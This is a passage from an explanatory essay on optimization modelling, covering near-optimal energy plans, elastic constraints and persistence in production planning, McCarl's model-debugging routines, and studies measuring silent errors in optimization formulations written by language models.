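3. Replace the objective with one that favours different plans. In the original version, the solver minimizes the sum of all variables that were above zero in earlier plans.
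4. Repeat until the search finds nothing new.

In the workshop, the objective is profit, so a tolerance of 1% requires a profit of at least 990. The first plan makes only the first product, so the second run minimizes the amount of that product and returns a plan to make 100 of the second product and none of the first. Every mixture of the two plans also meets the profit requirement. For example, making 50 of each product earns 995.

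Such mixtures are always possible in a convex model. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses this property to map all the designs of an energy import system within 10% of the lowest cost. Once a solver has found the outermost designs, any blend of them is also acceptable.

Trutnevyte generated 500 near-optimal plans for the UK, with a tolerance of 23% at the lower discount rate. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. She also selected nine plans that differed as much as possible. One relied mainly on coal, another had a second rush to gas, and several included wind farms.

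The range of costs in the near-optimal plans included the cost of the real system, but this is weak evidence for the method because Trutnevyte set the tolerance equal to the largest gap found in the earlier comparison, so the range was bound to be wide enough. A planner in 1990 would have had to guess the tolerance. The only evidence Trutnevyte could find on what people would accept came from interviews in Switzerland, where respondents said they would pay 30% more for an energy system that met other goals. The 500 plans also aren't a forecast. A technology that appears in half of them doesn't have a 50% chance of being built, because the sampling method picks corners of the near-optimal set, many of which cost exactly the maximum allowed.

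To measure how much choice a given tolerance allows, Schricker and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest possible capacity of each technology in each investment year, among plans that stay within the tolerance in all seven price scenarios. Since the lowest achievable regret is 2.2%, no plan satisfies a smaller tolerance. At 3.5%, the ranges were on average about 60% as wide as at 10%, so small departures from the optimum provided most of the choice available at 10%.

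However, a large part of these ranges was surplus capacity, which is equipment that a plan doesn't need and mostly doesn't run. A wide range can therefore mean only that the budget has room for an idle boiler, rather than for a useful alternative. Ranges also don't show which values are possible together. In the workshop, each product can range from 0 to 100, but the two amounts can't add up to more than 100. Schricker and colleagues therefore examined every pair of capacities, as mapping all combinations of the 58 capacities would be impractical.

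### Goals the model leaves out

The workshop's owner wants to keep customers who buy the second product, but the model only maximizes profit. The reduced cost of the second product is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so each item made for those customers lowers profit by 0.1. Parametric analysis would show how small a change in the first product's profit makes the plan switch products. The search for alternatives would produce the plan for 50 of each, which the owner might recognize as the right choice. All three methods show that serving these customers would lower profit only slightly, but they can't reveal that the owner wants to keep them.

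They also work only with variables and constraints that are in the model. *Spatial equity and decentralization trade-offs in deep decarbonization* (2026) gets a price for carbon dioxide emissions from the shadow price of an emissions limit in a model of the European power system. Trutnevyte's model has no such limit, so it gives no such price. She could calculate each plan's emissions only because she had emissions figures for each type of plant. If there is no data on a concern, such as a power line's effect on a landscape, it doesn't appear in any plan's results, and someone has to notice it.

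The tolerance limits which alternatives the search can find. Renewable sources were expensive for most of the period from 1990 to 2014, so even with a tolerance of 23% they appeared in very few of the 500 UK plans. A planner reading them would have had little reason to expect the wind farms the country later built.

Large data errors affect all the near-optimal plans. If Dantzig had asked for a different diet within 5% of the best score, the solver would have returned one with at least 475 gallons of vinegar, because no other food could have made up the difference.

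The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is using a least-cost model to plan where to build power plants and storage across Britain. NESO's published method rules out random sampling of the inputs because the model is too large, so analysts change selected inputs, such as the cost of solar farms, and optimize again. The model doesn't directly include the cost of balancing supply and demand from moment to moment, which a later planning stage will assess, according to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs*. NESO offers the energy secretary six plans to choose from rather than relying on the model alone to make the choice.

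### Prices when power stations come whole

Shadow prices are less informative when some decisions are all or nothing. NESO's model treats a nuclear power station as either built or not built. Suppose one station has a fixed cost of 500 and can supply up to 100 units of electricity at a running cost of 1 each. Gas can supply any amount at 8 per unit. Building the station pays off once demand exceeds about 71 units:

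| Demand | Cheapest plan | Total cost | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Gas only | 560 | 8 |
| 90 | Nuclear station | 590 | 1 |
| 110 | Nuclear station and some gas | 680 | 8 |

At a demand of 70, extrapolating from the price of 8 gives a cost of 720 for a demand of 90, far above the true 590. At 90, extrapolating from the price of 1 gives 610 for a demand of 110, well below the true 680. The rule that predictions can only be too optimistic no longer holds.

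An analyst can still get prices by fixing the all-or-nothing decisions at their best values and solving the remaining linear program, as in the last column of the table. These prices are correct only while the same stations remain the best choice. They also don't show whether a station is worth its fixed cost. At a demand of 90 and a price of 1, the nuclear station's revenue covers its running cost but none of its fixed cost of 500.

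The dual problem gives a different price, 6 per unit, which is the station's average cost at full output. This price gives a valid lower bound of 540 on the cost of meeting a demand of 90. The cheapest plan costs 50 more, and no single price gives a bound that high.

When every decision comes in whole units, one more unit of a scarce resource can have no value. A firm with 100 units of capacity and machines that need 30 each can run three machines. It needs 20 more units to run a fourth, so the first 19 add nothing.

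In a model with nonconvex functions, a solver may stop at a local optimum. The shadow prices it reports there apply only to small changes around that point, so they can't be used to tell whether a better plan exists elsewhere.

The search for alternatives still works in such models, but it guarantees less. Averaging a plan that has a nuclear station with one that doesn't gives half a station, so the planner can no longer produce intermediate plans by averaging those the solver has found. Each plan found is still usable if it meets the constraints and the cost limit, but a local search may miss whole groups of other plans. If C is only a local optimum, the cost limit will also be too high.

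## A manufacturer's production plan: safeguards in daily practice

A manufacturer revises its production plan every few weeks, so its safeguards have to work in ordinary meetings. In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) gives a first-person account of introducing an optimization model at an unnamed company, one of the world's largest manufacturers. The company had plants on several continents, hundreds of suppliers and dozens of product families. The model determines how many of each product to build, where, when and with which suppliers. The first version took a few weeks to build and solved in a minute or two, but persuading the planners to rely on it took much longer.

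DeJans reports that over two years the new system freed capacity for more than 40,000 additional finished units a year and improved profit by almost $400 million. He does not say what period the profit figure covers. It comes to almost $10,000 per extra unit if it covers one year and about half that if it covers both, although some of the profit may have come from elsewhere. He calls the figures aggregate and approximate, and outsiders cannot check them without the company's name. The account also has no comparison group, so other changes during those years may explain part of the gain. The article's first page lists his employer as the solver company Gurobi, while its closing biography lists Amazon. His description of how each safeguard worked is more useful than the totals, because readers can redo the arithmetic.

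### Finding the rules that conflict

Before the manufacturer had the model, dozens of planners each kept a spreadsheet of their own department's limits, and a coordinator reconciled them by hand. Contradictory limits could go unnoticed because nobody saw them all together. In one meeting about the model, a product planner said a plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. A manufacturing planner said no product could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a capacity planner said the plant could make at most 1,000 units in all. The solver found no feasible plan because the last two limits together capped the product at 400 units.

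With x for the units of the popular product and T for total output, the rules are x ≥ 600, x ≤ 0.4T and T ≤ 1,000. Together they require

600 ≤ x ≤ 0.4T ≤ 400,

which is impossible. This chain of inequalities is a certificate, like the one for the two-product workshop.

In a real model, these three rules would be hidden among thousands. Most commercial solvers can isolate a *minimal conflicting set*, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but would have a solution if any one of them were dropped. These three rules form such a set. Without the minimum, the plant can make 400 of the product; without the 40% rule, it can make 600; and without the capacity limit, it can make 600 out of a total of 1,500.

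A simple way to find such a set is to delete one constraint at a time and solve the model again. If the model becomes feasible, the constraint is part of the conflict and goes back in; otherwise it stays out. This is quick for a linear program, but it can take a long time when decisions must be in whole units, because each test is then a hard problem.

DeJans describes the result as the smallest set of inconsistent commitments, but according to Gurobi's documentation, a smaller one may exist. Suppose contracts also obliged the plant to make 1,100 units in total. That obligation would conflict with the capacity limit, and the solver might report either this pair or the original set. If the planners lowered the minimum for the popular product, they would resolve the original conflict but not this one.

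The set of conflicting constraints in a large model can be too long to interpret. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* therefore advises users to separate the limits they can change in the time available from those they can't. In its example, a plant can make 10 units of a product today and two customers want 8 and 5. The user marks the production limit as fixed, and the filtered report lists only the two orders. This works if the user knows which limits are really fixed. DeJans once watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes honoring a supplier's minimum order that had expired two quarters earlier. That planner would probably have marked the minimum as fixed.

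In the meeting about the 600 units, the product planner eventually said the minimum might be flexible if some customer commitments could move to the following month. None of the three rules included this option, and it came up because the planners could see which rules clashed.

The method detects only contradictions. If the minimum had been 350 units, the solver would have returned a plan, even if the contract that set the minimum had expired.

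### Putting a price on each rule

For rules that planners insisted on keeping, DeJans used *elastic constraints*. The solver may break such a constraint by an amount s, with a penalty of p × s, and it maximizes profit minus the total penalty. The user chooses p according to how important the rule is.

If the plant runs at its physical limit of 1,000 units, the 40% rule caps the popular product at 400, below the required minimum of 600. In this example, each unit of the popular product earns 30 more than the unit it displaces. The penalty is 50 for each unit below the minimum and p for each unit above the cap. Between 400 and 600, each additional unit therefore earns 30, avoids a penalty of 50 and adds a penalty of p. If p is 60, the solver makes 600 units and exceeds the cap by 200. If p is 100, it makes 400 and misses the minimum by 200. The solver switches between these plans at p = 80,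 which is also the shadow price of the cap when the cap is a hard limit.

Neither penalty produces a compromise of 500 units, for the same reason that the workshop's plan jumps from one corner to the other. The planner can get a compromise by making the penalty rise with the size of the violation. If the penalty is 50 per unit for the first 100 units of shortfall and 120 per unit for the next 100, then with p = 100 the solver sets production at 500 units.

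The 40% rule has a shadow price of 80 per unit, but only 30 of that is money. The other 50 is a penalty that one of the planners chose. Shadow prices are most convincing when they consist entirely of lost profit. A procurement manager at the manufacturer learned that a minimum purchase volume was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle, and removed it the same afternoon. The company had negotiated the minimum three years earlier, when demand was different.

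Brown and Rosenthal recommend penalizing violations of every constraint instead of forbidding them, because in their experience no constraint is infinitely valuable and managers are paid to deal with violations. These "elastic" constraints also make models with whole-number decisions easier to solve, since every candidate plan is then allowed, with a penalty for any constraint it breaks.

A strict limit can also produce silly plans. In *Optimizing Military Capital Planning*, Brown, Dell and Newman (2004) describe models of weapons purchases that leave a large sum unspent in some year because an attractive purchase would exceed the budget by a few dollars. With an elastic budget, the plan can include that purchase and incur a small penalty. To keep overspending from accumulating, Brown, Dell and Newman compare total spending to date with the total budget to date, so an overrun incurs a penalty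 every year until lower spending offsets it.

Elastic constraints also give the solver something new to exploit, because if the penalty is too low, the solver can break the rule whenever doing so improves the score. An elastic salt limit would have kept the bouillon cubes out of Dantzig's diet only if the penalty for the salt in a cube had exceeded what the cube added to the score.

### A choice of plans and a second objective

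The planners hesitated when they saw the first optimal plan. One pointed out a bad changeover, a switch of production from one product to another. Another noticed that the plan relied on an unreliable supplier increasing deliveries smoothly, and a third that it fell short of the volumes promised to a sales director. DeJans therefore had the solver return several plans within a few percent of the best objective value, much like the near-optimal plans in energy planning. The third-best plan avoided the changeover at a cost of 0.3% of margin.

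The 0.3% loss may not be real. Everyone at the company acknowledged that the demand forecasts were wrong, and an error of a few percent could easily reverse the ranking of two plans this close. The planner's knowledge of the changeover was probably more reliable than the model's ranking.

Another problem was that profit-maximizing plans in general moved production between products from month to month because of small differences in margin. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 units a month, divided between two products. The first earns 10 per unit in odd months and 9.9 in even months, and the second earns the reverse. The most profitable plan makes only the first product in odd months and the second in even months, for 10,000 a month. With the same mix every month, the plant earns an average of 9,950 a month, which is 0.5% less, and its workers and suppliers have steady work.

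Planners had always smoothed production by hand and thought of it as common sense, so nobody had listed it as an objective. DeJans added it by ranking the objectives. The solver first maximizes profit, then minimizes the monthly swings while a new constraint keeps profit close to the maximum. The tolerance on profit matters as much as the order of the objectives, although DeJans writes that "the order is the decision; the rest is bookkeeping". In the example, a tolerance of zero leaves the plan unchanged. A tolerance of 0.1% reduces the swing in each product from 1,000 units to 800, and 0.5% eliminates it. At the manufacturer, the planners could explore such settings themselves, because the system solved the model overnight for a large grid of tolerances, penalties and demand targets.

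An analyst could instead combine the objectives in a weighted sum. Brown and Rosenthal dealt with a model that had 14 objectives, each with at least ten times the weight of the one below it, so the largest weight was at least 10¹³ times the smallest. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors could outweigh the lowest objectives. Solving for one objective at a time avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues warn that a strict ranking can hide good trade-offs and suggest making the constraint on each higher-ranked objective elastic.

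### Staying close to the last plan

Ranked objectives smooth production within a plan, but the next plan can still contradict it. *Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) gives an example from the US Coast Guard, which used a model to assign 16 ships to weekly patrols, maintenance and training while minimizing travel time. After the Coast Guard published its summer 1994 schedule, a three-week absence of one ship, the *Sanibel*, moved back by three weeks. The solver's new optimum added or removed 52 weeks of patrol and affected 11 ships and 12 of the 13 weeks.

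To prevent this, an analyst can give the model *persistence*, which means limiting or penalizing changes from the previous plan. For yes-or-no decisions xⱼ, the number of changes is

Σxⱼ over the decisions that were 0 + Σ(1 − xⱼ) over the decisions that were 1.

This expression is linear, so adding it doesn't turn the model into a type that is harder to solve. For the Coast Guard, Brown and colleagues limited the revised schedule to the original 570 hours of travel, then minimized a weighted count of the changes. The result had 11 patrol changes, five of them for the *Sanibel*. The other schedule had 52 changes, so at least 41 of them weren't needed to stay within 570 hours.

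Persistence also offers some protection against errors in the formulation. Like tight bounds, limits on how far each variable may move from an accepted plan keep the solver in the area where the linear model is accurate enough to use, which Brown and colleagues call a *trust region*. But persistence can also preserve old mistakes. If the last plan met an expired supplier minimum, a revision that stays close to it will probably do the same.

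### The distant future and the end of the plan

The cereal maker Kellogg had a similar problem with the 18-month model it used to study questions such as where to add capacity. When planners changed only a few products' demand estimates for the later months, the solver rearranged production across plants, products and months. The new plan was optimal for the formulation, which treated a guess about a sales promotion more than a year away as a fact.

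The remedy was a short sliding window. The solver optimized months 1 to 5, fixed the decisions for month 1, then optimized months 2 to 6, and so on to month 18. It never solved all 18 months at once, so its plan may have been worse by the model's objective, but managers preferred the results. The window also made a shelf-life constraint unnecessary, because the solver no longer built up stock for demand more than five months away, and five months was a reasonable shelf life. Brown and Rosenthal likewise prefer short-sighted planning to long-term models that are "too clever about anticipating the distant future".

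But a short horizon causes *end effects*, which are distortions near the end of the plan. The model doesn't include demand after the last period, so leftover stock has no value in it. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* explains that production models commonly run stock down to zero by the last period, which can lead to shortages or excessive setup costs later.

Suppose a firm sells 100 units a month, starting a production run costs 400, and holding a unit for a month costs 1. The cheapest long-run plan is to make three months' supply at a time, which costs an average of 233 a month. A model with a four-month horizon misses this plan because a second run in month 4 would serve only one month of demand. The solver instead chooses either two runs of two months' supply or one run of four, both at 250 a month. Adding a value for the final stock to the objective corrects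 this. If the objective includes a credit of 167 for having 200 units left, which is what they will save later, the solver schedules three months' supply in each run.

A 25-year model for the US Navy, described in Brown and colleagues' article on military planning, retired ships near the end of the horizon without replacing them because the data included no designs for later ships. Many analysts deal with such end effects by planning further ahead than they need to and discarding the last part, although it is hard to know how much further is enough. Kellogg's sliding window does this at every step before the last, keeping only the first month of each five-month plan.

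### Adding constraints until the model agrees

The planners' objections improved the manufacturer's model, but objections can also make a model useless. According to DeJans, people in large organizations say that a model doesn't capture their situation and add constraints until its results match their views, rather than openly rejecting it. At first, the manufacturer accepted optimization only if it followed all existing rules and confirmed what everyone already believed.

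In the two-product workshop, suppose the managers want to make 40 of the first product and 60 of the second. They add rules that require at least 40 of the first and at least 60 of the second. With 100 units of capacity, their plan is now the only feasible one. The solver returns it with a valid proof of optimality, but the proof is no evidence that the plan is good, because the rules excluded every alternative.

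Dantzig also added constraints because he didn't like the solver's plans. But he could have justified the bouillon limit before seeing the menu, because too much salt is harmful in any diet. A planner who couldn't have justified a new rule before seeing the solver's output may just be protecting a favorite plan.

Removing each rule in turn and solving again shows how much that rule reduces profit, but this test can miss the effect of rules that overlap. Suppose two departments have each capped the workshop's first product at 40. Removing either cap alone leaves the profit at 994, so neither seems to reduce it, but removing both raises it to 1,000.

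Research on forecasting suggests when human intervention helps. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people are more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they have even slight control over its forecasts. This supports DeJans's view that planners accepted the system because they kept the final choice, but their acceptance doesn't show that the plans were good. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding the model when there was little historical data or the environment was very uncertain. They could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study that used laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers in the study reacted especially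 strongly to AI errors and made larger adjustments when AI performed poorly.

DeJans credits the system's adoption to tools that made the model's reasoning clear to planners. But clear reasoning may encourage people to overrule a model when they shouldn't. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues compared an interpretable algorithm with an uninterpretable one in a field experiment at a fashion company. As indicated by the title of their paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, the interpretable one may lead to worse decisions.

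### What the planners have to supply

These safeguards need people who know what the model leaves out, such as which changeovers cause trouble. Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Marrying math and mind*, write that planners have tacit knowledge that planning systems lack, and that they can negotiate with the outside world. Of the 59,404 articles on production planning that the review found, only 856 discussed the role of humans. At the manufacturer, new planners learned the job faster because the model contained knowledge that only senior staff had previously held. But planners who learn about the plant from the model may not notice what is missing from it.

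Planners also need time to inspect a plan, and the data go out of date while they do so. DeJans and John Elam have written a business novel about this problem. According to INFORMS's review, *The Decision Factory* (2026), optimal plans in the novel rest on assumptions that are almost always stale by the time anyone carries out the plans. The novel recommends replacing plans with policies, which are rules for responding to conditions as they arise. But a policy is harder to inspect than a plan, because a reviewer has to consider what actions it would lead to in many situations.

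Finally, the plan has to be short enough to read. Kellogg's weekly production model covered 20 weeks, several hundred packaged products and about a dozen production sites. With 300 products and 12 sites, that could mean 72,000 production figures. Reading them at five seconds each would take 100 hours, but the planners solved the model on Sunday mornings for a plan that began on Monday. Azani and colleagues note that too much information can itself lead to poor performance, so a longer report wouldn't necessarily help. Planners have to rely on totals and comparisons with the previous plan, which can hide small errors.

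## Optimization models written by language models: checking the formulation

When planners reject a plan, someone still has to find the mistake in the formulation that produced it. In the 1990s, Bruce McCarl, an agricultural economist at Texas A&M University, developed routines for this search. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now turn a written description of a problem into a formulation and solver code. Their output also needs checking, and most of the mistakes in it don't trigger an error message.

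### Tracing a strange result to its source

McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, begin with checks that use only the signs of the numbers. Suppose all variables must be zero or more. A constraint that requires a sum of positive terms to stay below a negative limit then rules out every plan, while one that requires a sum of negative terms to stay below a positive limit rules out nothing. An activity that earns money and loosens every constraint it appears in makes the profit unlimited. One that costs money and only uses up resources will never appear in a plan. These checks miss constraints that mix positive and negative coefficients, and wrong numbers with the right sign. Checking that all terms of a constraint have the same unit can catch some of those wrong numbers.

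McCarl's other routines use the solver. In *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, McCarl (1998) demonstrates them by planting an error in a model of two farms and then tracing it.

**Large bounds.** McCarl enters the price of Farm 1's cattle in cents instead of dollars, so that each animal earns $76,415 instead of $185, and deletes the limits on rented land. Profit is now unlimited, and solvers often report little more than that about such a model. McCarl then caps every profitable activity at a million units and solves again. The solution now has a million cattle and about 900,000 acres of rented land, all on Farm 1, so the analyst need only read the few rows that connect these variables. The missing land limits made the price error easy to notice. With the limits in place, the solver would have reported an ordinary optimum with 600 cattle on Farm 1 and a profit of about $46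 million.

**Artificial variables.** If the model requires 10 acres per animal instead of half an acre, Farm 1 can't feed its required minimum of 50 cattle on the 300 acres it can own or rent. McCarl adds an artificial variable that allows a shortfall, with a penalty of $1 million per missing animal. The solution then has 30 cattle and a penalty for the missing 20. Since one more acre would feed a tenth of an animal, the shadow price of Farm 1's land rises to about $100,000. Prices this large appear only on the constraints that conflict. This step is unnecessary with a solver that can isolate a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

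**Budgeting.** The hardest errors to find are those that leave the model with an optimum. McCarl enters Farm 2's corn yield in pounds, while the rest of the model counts bushels of 56 pounds. McCarl's *Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, a longer version with the full data, gives the correct yield as 128 bushels an acre and the wrong entry as 7,168. The first symptom is that feeding one animal on Farm 2 would lower profit by $8,055, when a return of $150 to $200 would be normal. McCarl multiplies everything the animal uses by its shadow price:

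| Item | Amount per animal | Price ($) | Effect on profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, less cash costs | | | +153.20 |
| Corn | 38.48 bushels | 2.29 | −88.04 |
| Hay | 0.74 tons | 53.54 | −39.62 |
| Land | 0.5 acres | 16,160.40 | −8,080.20 |
| Total | | | −8,054.66 |

The price of land is absurd and depends on what the plan grows there, so McCarl next draws up the same budget for an acre of Farm 2's corn. The acre costs $240 to farm and yields 7,168 bushels worth $2.29 each. The yield is obviously wrong.

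An analyst can also use row summing to trace quantities through the model's rows. The plan's $12.9 million profit comes from selling 5.7 million bushels of corn on Farm 1. The row for Farm 1's corn shows that it all came from Farm 2, and the row for Farm 2's corn shows 800 acres multiplied by 7,168.

McCarl built these routines into software for GAMS, a widely used modeling language, and his *GAMSCHK User Documentation* (2013) is still in the GAMS manual. Budgets are less reliable when decisions must be in whole units, because that distorts the shadow prices. Row sums still work, since they only add up the terms of one constraint for a given plan. Both methods require the analyst to know roughly what an acre is worth or how much corn it grows.

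### How often language models get the problem wrong

If generated code crashes, the language model can use the error message to try again. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that these messages help only with pure coding errors, which make up 21–31% of failures. When the formulation is wrong, the code usually runs without an error message and returns an optimum for a different problem. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review its own work on IndustryOR, a collection of industrial problems. Three rounds of review corrected 66.7% of the errors that had stopped the code or left no feasible plan, but only 21.4% of the silent errors.

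Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, measured silent errors by having experts read the formulations. They started with 484 written problems, each with a formulation and code that six operations researchers had certified. Thirteen language models then wrote their own versions, and experts judged 2,084 of the 6,292 results, about a third, to be wrong. The code returned the known optimal value in 4,788 cases, but 580 of those (12%) were still wrong, so comparing optimal values would have missed 28% of the wrong results. A formulation might say "at most two" where the description says "exactly two", or allow fractions of items that only come in whole units.

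Among answers that matched the known value, the share with a wrong formulation ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model tuned for this task. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, trained with feedback from a solver, matched the known value most often (90.3%) but ranked only seventh in the experts' judgment, with 71.9% fully correct. Training that rewards the right answer more than the right formulation would likely produce this pattern, but one model is weak evidence for the cause.

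Errors in the variables were the most common, affecting 1,126 results. The code did not match the formulation in 675, the constraints were wrong in 571, and the objective was wrong in 92. More than half of the coding errors came from Qwen3-4B, a very small model.

The problems in this study were easy. About 90% came from three collections of mostly standard exercises, and only ten came from IndustryOR. Li and colleagues left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because those models would have made too few errors to study.

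In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found far more errors on 190 retail problems with many interacting constraints, such as shelf lives, storage space and delivery delays. Code from DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems but matched the reference optimum for only 0.5%, which is one problem. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Language models often numbered the remaining shelf life backwards, so that fresh stock expired at once. Some mismatches may only be differences of convention. For example, the reference formulation has no storage charge for goods that expire the same night, while formulations by language models often include one. If the problem description doesn't say whether to include the charge, a defensible formulation can be counted as a mismatch.

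Newer models seem to make a different mix of errors. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a test on large-scale problems, the most common type of error was wrong constraints for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%) and programming defects for Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (32.0%). These percentages are shares of each model's errors, not error rates.

### Using language models as inspectors

Li and colleagues also built a detector out of language models. One component sends each case to specialists for the objective, variables, constraints and code, then merges their findings. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the same list of 83 error types and asked it to do everything in a single pass:

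| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing on a correct case (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| First finding names the exact type of a planted error (1,266 cases) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score for spotting wrong results (6,292 results) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged results that are wrong with the share of wrong results that the detector flags. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.50 here, so by this measure the single pass was barely useful. OptArgus was clearly better, but it still reported errors in about one in seven correct cases. With a different language model, OptArgus still did better, though only slightly at naming the exact type of error.

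*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes a method that uses the original description to locate an error, then corrects the formulation and code together. Comparing the formulation only with the code can miss an error that appears in both.

### What the other checks miss

The firm in the shadow-price example earns 3 and 2 per unit on its two products and fills its capacity of 100 with 60 of the first and 40 of the second, for a profit of 260. If it can also sell at most 50 of the second, a formulation that omits this limit still gives the same plan and profit, so it passes a comparison of optimal values. But if demand for the first product later drops to 40, the faulty formulation gives a plan with 60 of the second and a profit of 240, although the firm can earn at most 220.

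Comparing the formulation itself with a reference would reveal the missing limit. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) cites ORGEval, which tests whether two formulations have the same structure when drawn as networks. However, a strict structural test may reject a correct formulation that is only written differently, such as one that counts dozens instead of items or minimizes negative profit instead of maximizing profit. Both kinds of comparison also need a reference, which a firm with a new problem doesn't have.

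A formulation can be checked without a reference by changing an input and solving again. Lian and colleagues cut a capacity to a thousandth of its value. If the optimum moves by less than 5%, they assume the constraint is missing and ask the language model to repair the code. In their example, cutting the capacity of 50 lowers the profit from 260 to about 180 in the correct formulation but leaves it at 260 in the faulty one. On a collection of fairly short problems, this step raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. It made no difference to strict accuracy on the retail problems, where the formulations were mostly wrong in their overall structure.

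This test also rejects many correct formulations. If the firm's warehouse can hold 200,000 items, a thousandth of that space still holds all 100 items, so the profit doesn't change and the test rejects the formulation. Li and Hai applied the test to 326 correct formulations, and it flagged 54.9% of them.

Their own tests use only responses that every correct formulation must show. More capacity can never lower the best profit. Making an activity expensive enough must have the same effect as deleting it. If two products play identical roles, exchanging all their data must leave the optimum unchanged. *OptiLoop* (2026) includes a similar test of whether planned orders move in the right direction when a price changes. None of the 326 correct formulations failed Li and Hai's tests. They then planted thousands of single errors:

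| Planted error | Optimal value still correct | Caught with a reference formulation | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 5% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Term missing from the objective | 15% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| One number ten times too large | 30% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Constraint left out | 42% | 42.9% | 0% |

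Without a reference, the tests never catch an omitted constraint. Doubling a capacity that the formulation ignores leaves the profit unchanged, but so does doubling a capacity that the firm already has more of than it needs, so an unchanged profit doesn't prove that a constraint is missing. Li and Hai's system partly addresses this by rejecting any formulation that doesn't use all the numbers in the description. It can still accept a formulation that omits a rule without a number, such as the requirement that every truck return to its depot.

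Errors of scale are nearly as hard to detect. Suppose generated code multiplied Farm 2's corn yield by 56. A higher yield would still raise profit, as it should, so changing one number at a time would not reveal the error. Swapping all the data of the two farms would expose it, because the profit would drop from $12.9 million to about $5 million. If the code made the same mistake for both farms, it would pass this test too.

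The guarantee of no false alarms holds only if each number's role is identified correctly. When a language model assigned the roles, the tests flagged 155 formulations that had the right optimal value, and about three quarters of those flags came from misread roles. The guarantee also assumes that the solver finds the true optimum. In a nonconvex problem, a local solver may return a lower profit after a capacity increase only because it stopped at a different local optimum.

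Another check is to derive the formulation several times and see whether the results agree. Li and Hai had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight versions for each problem in NL4OPT, a collection of simple exercises. A single attempt was right 35.1% of the time, and the most common answer among the eight was right 39.3% of the time. For about half the problems, none of the eight was right. Voting helps most when the versions fail independently, but a single model given the same text eight times tends to repeat the same misinterpretation.

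A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, worked better as a judge. With five votes per case, it caught 93.2% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 11.7% of correct formulations. Most of the wrongly flagged formulations were flagged for allowing fractions where the reference also allowed them. Some of these flags may have been justified, since references can wrongly allow fractions.

### Errors in the reference answers

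*OptiMind* (2025) reports errors in 50% of the test problems in the IndustryOR benchmark and 41% of those in OptMATH. The errors include missing data, ambiguous wording, confusion over whole numbers and wrong solutions. Faculty and doctoral students in operations research spent a month cleaning the benchmarks, going over each one four times. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) puts IndustryOR's error rate at 54% and finds rates above 15% in all but one of the other benchmarks it examined. Li and Hai found that 18 of 207 published answers in NL4OPT contradict the benchmark's own reference formulations.

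A wrong reference answer makes a correct formulation look like a failure. Reference answers are also used to train automatic checkers. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to score how faithfully code follows a problem description, using code that returned the reference value as good examples. Some of those examples were probably wrong formulations that happened to give the right number. Searching for code with a high score still raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 47.6% to 64.3%, but that accuracy was also measured by comparing answers with reference values.

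### When the description leaves out a requirement

If the written description omits a requirement, a faithful formulation omits it too. A second author working from the same text will probably repeat the omission, and the reference answer will also lack the requirement. The OptArgus results don't cover this case, because the experts kept only problems with clear descriptions and correct answers.

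A language model can sometimes supply rules that belong to a standard type of problem. In an example from *Opt-Verifier* (2026) about finding the largest flow through a network, GPT-4o-mini left out the rule that whatever enters a junction must also leave it. It included the rule after being prompted to write down the standard formulation for this type of problem. Such a prompt is less likely to work for a rule peculiar to one firm, such as a promise to a particular customer.

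Adding unstated rules is also risky, since they may exclude good plans. Li and colleagues tell their baseline detector to accept an objective of minimizing profit if the description literally asks for it, and not to overrule the text on business intuition. This is reasonable when testing faithfulness to the text, but a client who wrote such a description would want someone to question it.

Dantzig's requirements for his diet had no limit on salt, so comparing a formulation with them would not have revealed that the limit was missing. McCarl's routines start from the result instead. A row sum of the diet's objective would have listed 200 bouillon cubes, and anyone who knew how salty they are would have seen the problem.

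## Food aid baskets: optimizing over a learned constraint

Some requirements are missing from a model because nobody knows how to write them down. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, needs cheap, nutritious baskets that people will eat, but no table lists how palatable a basket is. An earlier planning model relied on "unwritten rules" that its developers had worked out with nutrition experts. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) replaces these rules with a function fitted to data, an approach called *constraint learning*.

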